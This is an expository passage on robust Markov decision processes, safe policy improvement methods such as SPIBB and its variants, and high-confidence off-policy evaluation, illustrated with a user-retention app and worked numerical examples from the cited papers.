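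Petrik and Russell tested the methods on a single decision with five possible next states, using 200 simulated datasets and a tolerated failure rate of 5%. The Hoeffding and simple Bayesian bounds never failed, so they were wider than necessary. RSVF failed 5% of the time, as intended. In two full planning problems, however, none of the robust methods failed, so even RSVF was too cautious. The single-decision test also drew its true models from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used. A real planner's prior may be wrong, which would make the 95% confidence level wrong as well.

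*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in some directions, a Bayesian region is larger than a set tailored to the planner's goal by a factor at least on the order of √S, where S is the number of states. With 1,000 states, that factor is about 30, ignoring constants.

### Every state at its worst at once

Rectangular sets exaggerate the danger in another way, because they let the adversary choose the worst case in each state separately. Suppose an app has ten equally large groups of users, and a trial with 500 people from each group gives a staying probability of 0.94 every time. By the normal approximation, each estimate is accurate to within about 0.021. A rectangular set lets all ten probabilities fall by 0.021 together. If the errors are independent, though, the average over the groups is accurate to within about 0.007, so the adversary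 can lower it three times as far as the data justify. (If the trial fell in a holiday week that flattered every group, the errors are not independent and a joint fall is quite realistic.)

One alternative is to keep every model that fits the whole dataset well enough. A big error in one state then leaves less room for errors in other states. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that such sets are inherently non-rectangular, which brings back the difficulties of general uncertainty sets.

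Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, looked for a set that links uncertainty across states and still allows fast planning. They assume that the transition probabilities for each state and action are a fixed weighted average of a few shared factors, each of which is an uncertain probability distribution over next states.

Their healthcare example has five health states, a mortality state and three drug doses. Lower doses earn higher rewards because they are less invasive, and the mortality state earns nothing. The policy that is best for the estimated probabilities scores 100 if those estimates are correct. If each probability can be off by up to 0.05, the policy's worst-case score is 50.26 over the factor set and 45.75 over a state-rectangular set.

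Goyal and Grand-Clement then computed a robust policy for each set and tested both policies on 10,000 randomly perturbed models, in which the errors were independent. The table shows average scores.

| Largest error in a probability | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor policy, estimated model | 100.00 | 92.92 | 92.92 |
| State-rectangular policy, estimated model | 91.48 | 91.35 | 89.56 |
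| Factor policy, random models | 82.08 | 76.57 | 73.77 |
| State-rectangular policy, random models | 74.52 | 70.11 | 64.94 |

The factor policy did better in every column but added little protection. At an error of 0.09, it raised the worst case over its own set only from 35.63 to 36.56, while the state-rectangular policy raised the worst case over its set from 31.51 to 38.69.

Grand-Clément's later notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), prove that when rewards do not depend on the next state, a factor set has the same worst case as the smallest state-action-rectangular set containing it. The rewards in the healthcare experiment depend only on the current state and the dose, so the links between states cannot explain why the factor set's worst cases were milder. The difference in the sets' sizes probably explains it. In each state, the state-rectangular set's total error budget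 for all three doses was √3 (about 1.7) times the budget of a single factor, and the adversary could apply all of it to the dose the policy used. The experiment therefore shows the effect of an oversized set more clearly than the effect of rectangularity.

When rewards do depend on the next state, the links can matter, but finding the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard even with a single factor, as the notes prove.

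### Using what links the states

Links between states also help earlier, when the planner estimates the probabilities. If the ten user groups share one staying probability, the trial has 5,000 observations of it instead of 500, and the interval shrinks by a factor of about three. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) uses shared parameters in this way and reports better policies and stronger guarantees from the same data. The planner can then convert the narrower estimates back into separate intervals for each transition, which keeps the computation manageable. But if the groups don't share a probability, as with Fader and Hardie's loyal and disloyal customers, a pooled interval could exclude the true value for both kinds of customer.

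Another approach, the "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice" model of Mannor, Mebel and Xu, lets the adversary change the probabilities for at most k combinations of state and action. This would suit a service that expects local trouble, such as a rival launching in one or two cities, rather than a recession. However, *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) proves that even with k = 2 it is NP-hard to decide whether any deterministic policy has a worst-case reward above zero. The model is tractable if only the rewards are uncertain and the policy may randomise, or if both the policy and the adversary can react to events as they happen.

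A designer who knows the main regimes can build the set from them. The mixture sets of Li and colleagues combine models such as low, normal and peak demand, and let the designer restrict the models' weights. Suppose the new policy's staying probability is 0.94 in a normal season and 0.90 in a bad one. With unrestricted weights, the worst case is 0.90, which gives a value of 8.28, and the planner keeps the current policy. If the normal season must have at least 80% of the weight, the worst case is 0.932, the value is 10.47, and the planner switches. The 80% does not come from a trial, so the designer has to defend it on other grounds. The sets are still rectangular by state, so they allow one kind of user to be in a bad season while another is in a normal one.

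### Choosing among equally robust policies

Policies that tie for the best worst case can perform very differently in ordinary conditions. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. An agent starts in a state with no reward and tries to reach one that gives a reward of 1 per step. Action A gets it there with probability ξ and action B with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0 and neither action ever works, so every policy has a value of 0. Robust planning therefore gives no reason to prefer B, although B is better for every other value of ξ. At ξ = 0.25 and a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing B has a value of 4.5, while always choosing A has a value of only 2.9.

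Abate and colleagues call a policy best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and strictly better under at least one. They prove that for state-rectangular sets some policy is always both optimally robust and best-effort, and their algorithm finds one with little more computation than robust value iteration. There seems to be no good reason not to use it when several policies tie for the best worst-case return. But it only chooses among those tied policies, so it never accepts even a slightly lower worst-case return in exchange for a large gain under all the other models.

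### Other ways to weigh the risk

Regret is one criterion that does make that trade. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines it as the gap between a policy's value in a model and the best value any policy could achieve in that model. A minimax-regret planner picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse this rule with max-min, although the two agree only in special cases.

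The retention example differs from those cases. Suppose the staying probability is between 0.92 and 0.96, roughly the range the normal approximation gives for 500 users. If the company switches and the true probability is 0.92, it loses 0.73 per user compared with staying put. If it stays put and the true probability is 0.96, it misses a gain of 3.38. Between these two policies, the minimax-regret choice is to switch and the max-min choice is to stay put.

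A planner with a posterior can use a risk measure instead, such as a low percentile of the return. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) applies the percentile to the posterior at each step of the Bellman equation. The policy becomes less cautious as data accumulate and the posterior narrows. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) covers a broader family of risk measures and shows that, for ordinary costs, the problem becomes a standard MDP once the posterior has converged to the true model.

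The next table applies each rule to the 500-user trial. The percentile rows assume a roughly normal posterior centred on 0.94, with a standard deviation of 0.0106.

| Criterion | Current policy | New policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the best estimate | 10.26 | 11.21 | New |
| Worst case, 0.92 to 0.96 | 10.26 | 9.52 | Current |
| 5th percentile of value | 10.26 | 9.71 | Current |
| 25th percentile of value | 10.26 | 10.54 | New |
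| Largest regret (lower is better) | 3.38 | 0.73 | New |

Under this posterior, the new policy has about a one in six chance of being worse. The company cannot tell from the trial data alone whether that risk is acceptable, because the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be and how easily the company could reverse it.

Regret has an advantage when every policy fails in some environments. A max-min adversary will choose one of these environments, and the planner learns nothing from it. Such an environment causes no regret, so a regret-based adversary looks for cases where a better choice was available. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses this rule to address trained systems pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations. But low regret doesn't guarantee a minimum return, and a very optimistic model in the set can lead the planner to make a risky change.

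### Is it sensible to plan for the worst?

The argument for a worst-case bound is strongest when a bad policy would do lasting damage and there is little data. The bound also counters the optimizer's curse. Petrik and Russell add that people who see a low guaranteed return before deployment can still collect more data or keep the existing policy.

The main argument against a large set is that the environment is usually not an adversary. Abate and colleagues give the example of a drone in uncertain wind, which blows the same way whatever the drone's policy is. Preparing for the worst wind lowers performance in all the others. Goyal and Grand-Clement found a similar loss when deciding when to repair a machine. At an error of 0.09, the state-rectangular policy raised the worst-case score only from 85.46 to 86.62 and lowered the score under the estimated model from 100 to 97.81. The robust policy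 for their factor set was the same as the ordinary policy, which they took as a sign that robustness may have been unnecessary there.

Worst-case planning can also prolong the uncertainty it guards against. In the retention example, the robust planner rejects the new policy for lack of data, and nobody will collect that data without running a larger trial. A company that plans this way should budget separately for experiments.

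Some systems plan for the worst case over a set of environments that nobody explicitly chose. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that several standard methods for learning cautiously from logged data are equivalent to solving a robust MDP. In the classic model-free methods, the implied set treats the transitions in the data as certain and puts all the uncertainty in the rewards. A team worried about users leaving, which is a matter of transitions, could therefore be using a method that guards against uncertainty in the rewards instead.

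## How can a new policy keep the old one's behaviour where data are thin?

A robust planner gives the policy already in use no special protection. A company could add some by changing the policy only where it has enough data. Suppose an app has logged thousands of weeks with new users and only a handful with people who came back after a year away. The company could change the policy for new users and leave it alone for everyone else. This makes better use of the data than testing each new policy as a whole and keeping the old one whenever the test fails. A policy that serves new users better may fail such a test just because nobody knows how well it would serve returning users.

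### Comparing two policies in the same environment

Petrik and colleagues look for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the baseline:

max over π of [ min over P in U of ( R(π, P) − R(π_B, P) ) ],

where π_B is the baseline policy, U is the uncertainty set and R is the expected discounted return. They call this minimising robust baseline regret. The baseline scores exactly zero on this measure, so the best policy never scores below zero. If the true environment is in U, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline.

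The more common test requires the new policy's worst return over U to be at least as high as the baseline's best return over U. These two returns may come from different environments, although only one environment can be the true one.

Suppose a company knows only that its users stay from one week to the next with a probability between 0.92 and 0.96. A new welcome screen would earn an extra 0.2 in each user's first week and change nothing else. The current policy is worth between 7.94 and 11.36 per new user, and the policy with the welcome screen between 8.14 and 11.56. The usual test compares the new policy's lowest value, 8.14, with the current policy's highest, 11.36, and rejects the welcome screen, although it is better by 0.2 whatever the staying probability is. The current policy would also fail this test if compared with itself, because 7.94 is less than 11.36.

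The gap between the usual test and the robust-regret criterion can be much wider. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the baseline returns +10 or −10, depending on the environment, and a better policy returns 11 or −9. The usual test compares the better policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, +10. The robust-regret criterion compares the two policies in the same environment, so it shows a certain gain of 1.

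### When only a mixture is sure to help

The policy with the largest guaranteed gain may have to choose at random. Petrik and colleagues show this with a problem that has two plausible environments and two possible changes to the baseline.

| Policy | Return in environment 1 | Return in environment 2 | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Change A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Change B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
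| A or B, each half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Change A helps only in the first environment and B only in the second, so neither is sure to improve on the baseline. A policy that picks A with probability p and B otherwise has an average gain of p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second. The smaller of these gains is largest at p = 1/2, where both equal 0.5. The best deterministic policy guarantees a gain of zero, so no fixed multiple of its guaranteed gain can match that of the randomised policy.

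An ordinary robust planner would choose B because it returns 2 in both environments, whereas the mixture can return as little as 1.5. B is the better choice when the return must stay above some minimum, and the mixture is better when the planner must show an improvement on last year's system.

### Why the exact answer is hard to compute

Finding the policy with the largest guaranteed gain is NP-hard, even on the rectangular uncertainty sets that make ordinary robust planning fast. The adversary must pick one environment for both the old and new policies. Worse outcomes in a state that both policies visit lower both returns. Whether they also reduce the new policy's gain depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which in turn depends on the adversary's choices in other states. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the least favourable environment is NP-hard even when the new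 policy is fixed.

They also give two limits on how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best possible one. The first is the baseline's own shortfall. The second multiplies the errors in the estimated probabilities by the same large factor as the earlier bound for a planner who trusts the estimated model, which was 912 in the retention example. The earlier bound used the largest error anywhere, but this one adds the average error over the states the optimal policy visits to the average over the states the baseline visits, so errors in states that neither policy reaches don't affect it.

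In the retention example, the baseline's shortfall is the more useful limit. If the new policy's staying probability is 0.94, the current policy falls short by a little under 1 per user, while an error of 0.02 for the new policy makes the second limit about 18. The usual accept-or-reject method has the same bound, so the bound is no reason to prefer either method. The case for robust regret therefore depends on examples like the welcome screen.

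The problem becomes easy when the planner knows the transition probabilities for every action the baseline takes. The baseline's return is then the same throughout U, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy the planner chooses. The problem reduces to ordinary robust planning, which fast algorithms can solve. The retention example was like this when the company knew the current policy's staying probability almost exactly.

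### Treating the baseline as known

Petrik and colleagues base an approximate method on this easy case. Their algorithm sets the error to zero for every action the baseline takes, keeps the estimated errors for all other actions, and solves the resulting robust problem. They give two reasons. The data often come from running the baseline, so its transition probabilities may be well estimated. Errors also tend to affect the old and new policies similarly, so they partly cancel when the two are compared.

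This changes the decision in an earlier version of the retention example, where both policies had an L1 radius of 0.20. Ordinary robust planning switched to the new policy because its worst-case value was 5.94, compared with 5.19 for the current policy. The approximate method keeps the current policy because it uses that policy's estimated value of 10.26 instead of its worst case.

The shortcut loses the guarantee if the baseline's estimates are wrong. If the probability that users stay under the current policy is 0.97 instead of 0.95, that policy is worth 12.74, and the method could replace it with one worth 11.

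Laroche and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that if the baseline has some chance of taking each action in every state, the algorithm treats every transition as known and becomes an ordinary planner that treats its estimates as correct. This matters for online services, which often randomise their actions. They add that the method needs a separate safety test to keep its guarantee, and that this test always failed in their experiments.

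Petrik and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated problems. One was a website with 36 states, a state for each combination of 12 stages of a visit and 3 levels of customer satisfaction. The baseline was the best policy that ignored satisfaction, and the data came from actions chosen at random. On average over 40 runs, the approximate method improved on the baseline even with few samples, where it also did significantly better than the alternatives. The planner that used its estimates as if they were correct sometimes did much worse than the baseline. Because the actions were random, the data did not favour the baseline's actions, so the method worked here without the first of its two justifications.

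The other problem was trading electricity with a battery. The planner had a model of the battery, so only the movements among 10 price levels were uncertain, rather than about 1,000 combinations of state and action. The baseline grouped the 10 price levels into 3. High prices were rare in the data, which made some states much more uncertain than others. The approximate method did best in most cases, but the results are averages over only five runs.

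### Copying the baseline where counts are low

Laroche and colleagues proposed a simpler rule that also works for baselines that randomise. They call it safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. The planner chooses a threshold N and then takes these steps:

1. Count how often each action appears in each state in the logged data.
2. Mark every combination of state and action with fewer than N observations.
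3. Give each marked action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value.
5. Estimate the values again under the resulting policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

The next table, with numbers from Laroche and colleagues, shows one round of this in a single state with four actions. The last column is for a variant of the method.

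| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough data? | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 4 | 0.2 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |

SPIBB moves B's probability to C, which raises the average estimated value from 2.6 to 3.0. An ordinary planner would always choose D because of its high estimate, which rests on few observations. SPIBB keeps D's probability at 0.2, so an estimate that is high by chance cannot make the policy choose D more often.

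The variant lets the planner reduce the probability of a poorly observed action but never increase it, so the planner drops A and reaches an average of 3.2. Laroche and colleagues have no safety guarantee for this variant, yet it was usually safer than the original rule in their experiments. They attribute this to the fact that a sensible baseline tends to take better-than-average actions. When they collected the data with random actions instead, the original rule did slightly better.

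Copying is safe even though the planner can't predict where the copied actions lead. The proof treats a stretch of copied behaviour as one long step. The log came from the baseline, so it contains many such stretches and records where they end up, even if each rare action within them appears only once or twice. The new policy takes over only when it reaches a choice that the log covers well.

SPIBB cannot improve on a baseline that always takes the same action in each state. A log of that baseline's behaviour contains no other actions, so every alternative has a count of zero and SPIBB returns the baseline unchanged. It can make an action more common only if the existing system already takes it sometimes. The pushier feed in the retention example would first need a randomised trial, such as the one with 500 users.

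### How large the threshold must be

SPIBB meets the standard for safe policy improvement, with a tolerated chance of failure δ and a tolerated shortfall

ζ = [4V/(1 − γ)] · √[(2/N) · log(2·S·A·2^S/δ)] − (estimated gain over the baseline).

Here V is the largest possible return, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. A higher threshold N reduces the first term but leaves fewer places where the policy may change. A threshold of zero gives the ordinary planner, and a very high one reproduces the baseline exactly.

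Earlier bounds for trusting the estimated model depend on how often the least-observed action appears in the dataset. In Laroche and colleagues' experiments, some actions never appeared, which made that kind of bound useless. SPIBB instead lets the planner choose a minimum count, N. It copies the baseline policy for actions observed fewer than N times, so they no longer affect the guarantee.

However, the formula requires a great deal of data. One of Laroche and colleagues' test problems has 25 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. With a threshold of 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 128, although returns in this problem cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of each action that the planner wants to change. Galesloot and colleagues, who combine SPIBB with a shield that blocks dangerous actions, also call the data requirement substantial.

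Practitioners therefore choose the threshold by experiment. The theorem shows why a higher threshold is safer, but at the values they use, its bound on the loss is at least as large as any possible loss. The evidence that SPIBB is safe with realistic amounts of data comes from simulations.

### How SPIBB performs

In the 25-state problem, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline's return is 0.4 and the best policy's is 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting, trained a policy on each dataset, and measured the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%.

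The ordinary planner improved on the baseline on average but did very badly in its worst runs, sometimes even with large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large log might contain only one or two examples. If those happened to turn out well, the planner built its policy around them. SPIBB stayed close to or above the baseline even in its worst runs. The exceptions came from low thresholds combined with logs of only 10 trips across the grid.

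The robust planner did worse than the ordinary one. Its policy stayed in the middle of the grid and never went to the goal, because the data were most plentiful in the middle and the adversary had the least freedom there. The worst-case return was a valid bound, but a useless policy whose outcomes are well understood can have a better worst case than a policy that reaches the goal.

Petrik and colleagues had proposed another simple remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward for rarely tried actions. On the grid, it did very well on average with a penalty of 0.003. At 0.002 or below it behaved like the ordinary planner, and at 0.004 or above it also ignored the goal. Even at the best setting, its worst runs on small datasets did worse than the baseline.

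Laroche and colleagues then used randomly generated problems with 50 states and baselines of varying quality. SPIBB was too cautious when the baseline was poor and data were scarce, because almost any change was an improvement. The ordinary planner performed better in those cases and was also safe. When the baseline was already close to the best policy, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. This standard of safety is lenient, because they still count performance as good when a policy falls below the baseline by half the distance between the baseline and the optimum.

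This suggests, as a rough rule, that copying the old policy is most useful to a company when that policy is already good, because many changes could then make it worse. If the old policy is bad, a cautious method mostly preserves its faults.

### Small changes instead of none

SPIBB treats an action with 19 observations quite differently from one with 20. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget for each state. A policy may depart from the baseline as long as

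Σ e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_B(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the actions in state s, e(s,a) is the estimated error for action a, and ε is the budget. Changing the probability of a well-observed action uses little of the budget, and changing that of a rare one uses a lot.

Suppose action A has an error of 0.05 and action B, with a hundredth as many observations, has an error of 0.5. Moving probability m from A to B uses 0.55m of the error budget. A budget of 0.11 therefore allows a move of 0.2, so if the baseline takes B 10% of the time, the new policy could take it 30% of the time. Under SPIBB, B would stay at 10% if its count were below the threshold.

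This flexibility weakens the theoretical guarantees. The simplest one covers only a single round of improvement over the baseline. The guarantee for the full method assumes that errors do not grow too quickly from one step to the next, which depends on the true transition probabilities, and these are unknown. The possible loss also grows with the cube of the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), while SPIBB's grows linearly if the largest possible return is fixed. In simulations, though, the soft method was better on average and safer than SPIBB, including on random problems with a strong baseline.

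### When nobody knows the old policy

All these methods need to know how likely the baseline is to choose each action in each state. A company usually has these probabilities for its own software, but not for decisions made by people, such as doctors or support staff. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from the log as the fraction of visits to each state in which each action was taken.

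Estimating the old policy adds a term to the possible loss, and no choice of threshold can remove it. Simão and colleagues explain that without this term, someone could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and claim a guarantee of doing as well as that policy. The term shrinks with the number of separate trajectories, not the number of steps. Each user's later states depend on the earlier ones, so a long log from a few users is much less useful than its size suggests.

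Simão and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated helicopter that gets more reward the closer it flies to one corner of an area. Position and speed vary continuously, so no state recurs exactly. The methods therefore used a "pseudo-count", which treats visits to similar states as partial observations of the same state. The theorems don't cover this experiment, because a neural network estimated the values. The table shows how many of the 1,000 trained policies beat the baseline's average score of 2.27, and the score that all but the worst 1% exceeded.

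| Method | Beat baseline, 3,000 steps | Worst 1%, 3,000 steps | Beat baseline, 10,000 steps | Worst 1%, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, known baseline | 92.8% | 1.90 | 99.2% | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 1.43 | 97.3% | 2.15 |
| Soft version, known baseline | 99.0% | 2.31 | 100.0% | 2.82 |
| Soft version, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 1.71 | 99.6% | 2.47 |
| Reward penalty | 0.6% | −0.99 | 87.6% | 0.23 |
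| Ordinary deep learning method | 0.1% | −1.00 | 7.6% | −1.00 |

The estimated baselines in the table come from a neural network trained to imitate the logged actions. With 10,000 steps, not knowing the old policy made little difference. With 3,000 steps it mattered a lot, and SPIBB beat the baseline only slightly more than half the time. The average score can mislead, as it does for the reward penalty with 10,000 steps. The penalty averaged 3.16, more than SPIBB with an estimated baseline (2.97), but its worst 1% of policies scored 0.23 or less.

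SPIBB's thresholds in this experiment were only 1 and 3 pseudo-observations. Simão and colleagues took the settings for the known baseline from earlier experiments on the same task and searched for good settings for the estimated baselines. A company that lacks a reliable simulator of its users would have to try out bad policies on real people to tune a threshold like this.

### Getting more from the same data

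A later paper, *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025), reduces the amount of data needed by using a tighter bound from earlier research. The term that grew with 2^S grows only with S²A² in this bound. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, this cuts the required threshold by a factor of about 30. It helps much less in small problems. On the 25-state grid, a margin of 0.1 would still require about 18 million observations per action, instead of 33 million.

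Their first contribution is to pool shared probabilities in SPIBB, as described earlier for robust planning, and apply the threshold to the pooled count. Suppose an app has ten groups of users who respond to a feed in the same way, with 120 observations of each group. With a threshold of 1,000, SPIBB would copy the old policy for all ten groups. The pooled version can change the policy for every group because the pooled count is 1,200.

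Engelen and colleagues also remove actions that cannot be optimal. They remove an action if its best possible outcome is worse than what the planner can guarantee from the same state in the worst case. This check needs no data, only a list of the possible outcomes and their rewards. A more exact version was impractical. One solver took six hours to show that a single action could not be removed, and another had not finished after twelve hours.

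The tests of these ideas covered five simulated problems, with 1,024 random datasets each. Pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 in two problems, a grid and a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions reduced it by about as much in the two problems that had removable actions. Neither technique helps in a problem that lacks the structure it relies on.

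Pooling also made the worst runs worse in some problems, because one estimate that was wrong by chance affected the plan in many states. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this effect in rock-paper-scissors and still reduced the amount of data needed. Engelen and colleagues point out that every loss was within the margin the theory allows, but that margin was far too loose to be reassuring in one problem, a simulated taxi service, where it was about 2,895.

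Shared probabilities are also easier to establish for a machine than for a population. A robot's wheel may slip equally often in every room, but Fader and Hardie's loyal and disloyal customers renewed at different rates.

### Beyond counting

Counting does not scale to systems with millions of distinct states. Engelen and colleagues mention a method that extends SPIBB to larger problems by searching ahead from the current state instead of planning for every state in advance. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) use no counts in *Deep SPI*. Their system learns a compressed description of each state and a "world model" that predicts rewards and next states. It collects new data after every update.

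Their theorem limits how much the policy may change at once. The new probability of each action, divided by its old probability, must stay between 2 − C and C, where C is less than 1/γ and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.95, no action's probability can change by more than about 5% of its current value, so a feed shown to 10% of users could be shown to at most about 10.5% after the change. Within this limit, the true improvement is at least the improvement the model predicts, minus a margin that depends on the model's average error. That average covers only the states that the current policy produces, so the error can be estimated without visiting every state.

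Delgrange and colleagues also describe a danger that a count threshold would miss. In a small maze, two corridors end in cells that give the same reward as long as the agent keeps moving right. Moving up earns a large reward in one cell and a much larger loss in the other. If the system is trained while the agent moves right, the rewards give it no basis for distinguishing the two cells. PPO, a standard training algorithm that discourages large policy changes, merged them and earned about 4.8, while the new method kept them apart and earned about 8.

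The same could happen with two kinds of user who respond alike to the current feed but very differently to a new one. If the system represents them as a single state, their combined count is higher than either count alone, so SPIBB is more likely to change what both see.

On 57 Atari games, the new method scored higher overall than both PPO and PPO with an added world model. The version tested discourages changes beyond the limit but does not forbid them, so it follows the theorem only approximately. Delgrange and colleagues also trained the policy entirely on trajectories generated by the world model. The policy learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was lower than those of the standard methods.

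This approach always compares the new policy with the previous version, whereas SPIBB compares it with a fixed policy that people already trust. Many small changes can therefore add up to a large one. If an action's probability rises by 5% of its current value with each update, it can go from 1% to 50% in 81 updates, which would take about 17 days at Cursor's fastest pace of one update every five hours. Each update may also perform slightly worse than the last, within the allowed margin, and over many updates these losses can leave the policy performing well below the original. A team that updates this often would need to keep the original policy and compare each new version with it as well as with the previous one.

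## When does logged user feedback justify replacing the current policy?

SPIBB limits where a new policy may differ from the old one. A company can instead train any policy and then use the old policy's logs to check whether the new one is good enough to release, before any user encounters it. This is called off-policy evaluation. It is difficult because the logs record how people responded to the old policy's choices, and the new policy would have made different ones.

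### Reweighting the log

Suppose an app opens on either a page of articles or a page of short clips. The current policy picks at random, showing articles 90% of the time and clips 10%. In a log of 1,000 visits, 900 people saw articles, and 450 of them clicked on something. The other 100 saw clips, and 60 of them clicked. The overall click rate is 51%. A proposed policy would show each page half the time.

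Importance weighting multiplies each logged reward by

w = (probability of the logged action under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy).

A click on articles gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and a click on clips gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The estimated click rate is (450 × 0.56 + 60 × 5)/1,000 = 0.55, the expected midpoint between the two pages' rates of 50% and 60%. The method doesn't require a model of how users behave, but the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take, and those chances must have been recorded correctly.

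The estimate is noisy because more than half of the weighted clicks come from 60 people. Its standard error is 0.037, compared with 0.016 for a live trial of the new policy with 1,000 visits. For this comparison, the log is as informative as a live trial with about 185 visits.

The noise grows quickly if the new policy differs greatly from the old one or if the reward depends on a series of decisions. The weight for a series is the product of the weights for each decision. Weights always average 1, so their average square measures how widely they vary.

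| New policy shows clips | Average squared weight, one decision | Ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of the time | 1.03 | 1.3 |
| 50% of the time | 2.8 | 27,000 |
| Always | 10 | 10 billion |

In the last row, only users who happened to see clips ten times in a row provide useful data, and the old policy produces one such user in every 10 billion. A small change is easy to evaluate over ten decisions, but a large one is practically impossible. This is one reason much of the work on recommenders treats each recommendation as a separate decision with its own immediate reward. That makes the statistics manageable, but the test then cannot detect a policy that gets more clicks this week and loses users next month.

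### A test with a default answer

An estimate of 0.55 does not by itself justify a switch from 0.51. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposed computing a lower confidence bound on the new policy's return from the log. One version is

lower bound = mean − √(2·log(2/δ)·variance/(n − 1)) − 7b·log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where the mean and variance are those of the n weighted rewards, b is the largest value a weighted reward can take, and δ is the tolerated chance that the bound is wrong. For the app, with δ = 0.05, this gives 0.55 − 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.41. The log cannot rule out that the new policy is much worse than the current one. With the same click rates, the lower bound would pass 0.51 at about 8,200 visits.

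The same three researchers turned the bound into a rule for releasing policies. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the designer sets a floor for performance and a value of δ, and the procedure then runs as follows:

1. Split the log into two parts.
2. Search the first part, by any method, for a promising policy.
3. Compute the lower bound on that policy's return from the second part.
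4. Release the policy if the bound is above the floor. Otherwise keep the existing policy.

The chance of releasing a policy whose return is below the floor is then at most δ. If the floor is the current policy's return, this is called safe policy improvement. The designer can use any search method in step 2, because the guarantee comes entirely from step 3. The researchers tested the procedure on a small grid, the standard mountain car control problem, and a digital marketing problem with real-world data.

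*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) generalised the idea with "Seldonian" algorithms. The designer writes each unwanted behaviour as a quantity that must stay below a limit, and chooses how much risk of breaking the limit is acceptable. The algorithm searches for a solution using one part of the data, tests it against every limit using the other, and may return no solution if it finds none acceptable. The group used this approach to predict students' grades from entrance exams, with data on 43,303 students according to UMass Amherst. They also used it to choose insulin doses that avoid dangerously low blood sugar. They tested this on a blood glucose simulator and not on patients, according to Stanford News' *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors*.

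So a rise in complaints can block a company's release even if clicks go up. But each extra limit needs its own data, and a company that requires a new policy to pass several tests will keep the old one more often.

### Why the test data must be fresh

Suppose a team tries 100 candidate policies, all slightly worse than the current one, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the results are independent, the probability that at least one candidate passes is 99.4%. A team that picks the winner and relies on a bound computed from the same data will almost always release a worse policy. If the team tests the winner on data it has never used, the chance of a pass is again 5%. Training a policy on a log amounts to trying a vast number of candidates, so the same problem arises even if the team looks at only one finished policy.

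Repeated releases cause a milder version of this problem. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (ICML 2015) put the chance of accepting any bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ, where δ is the bound for a single round. Its errata (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. The rounds share training data, so they are not independent, and Thomas left open whether the slightly better bound for independent rounds, 1 − (1 − δ)^k, also holds.

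With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and guarantees nothing. At Cursor's fastest pace, that takes about four days. A team can divide the 5% among the 20 rounds instead and test each at δ = 0.0025. For the app this raises the number of visits per test from about 8,200 to 14,800, which seems a modest price. (All of these bounds assume that next month's users resemble those in the log, and forecasting future performance needs separate methods.)

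### Logs that record only what people saw

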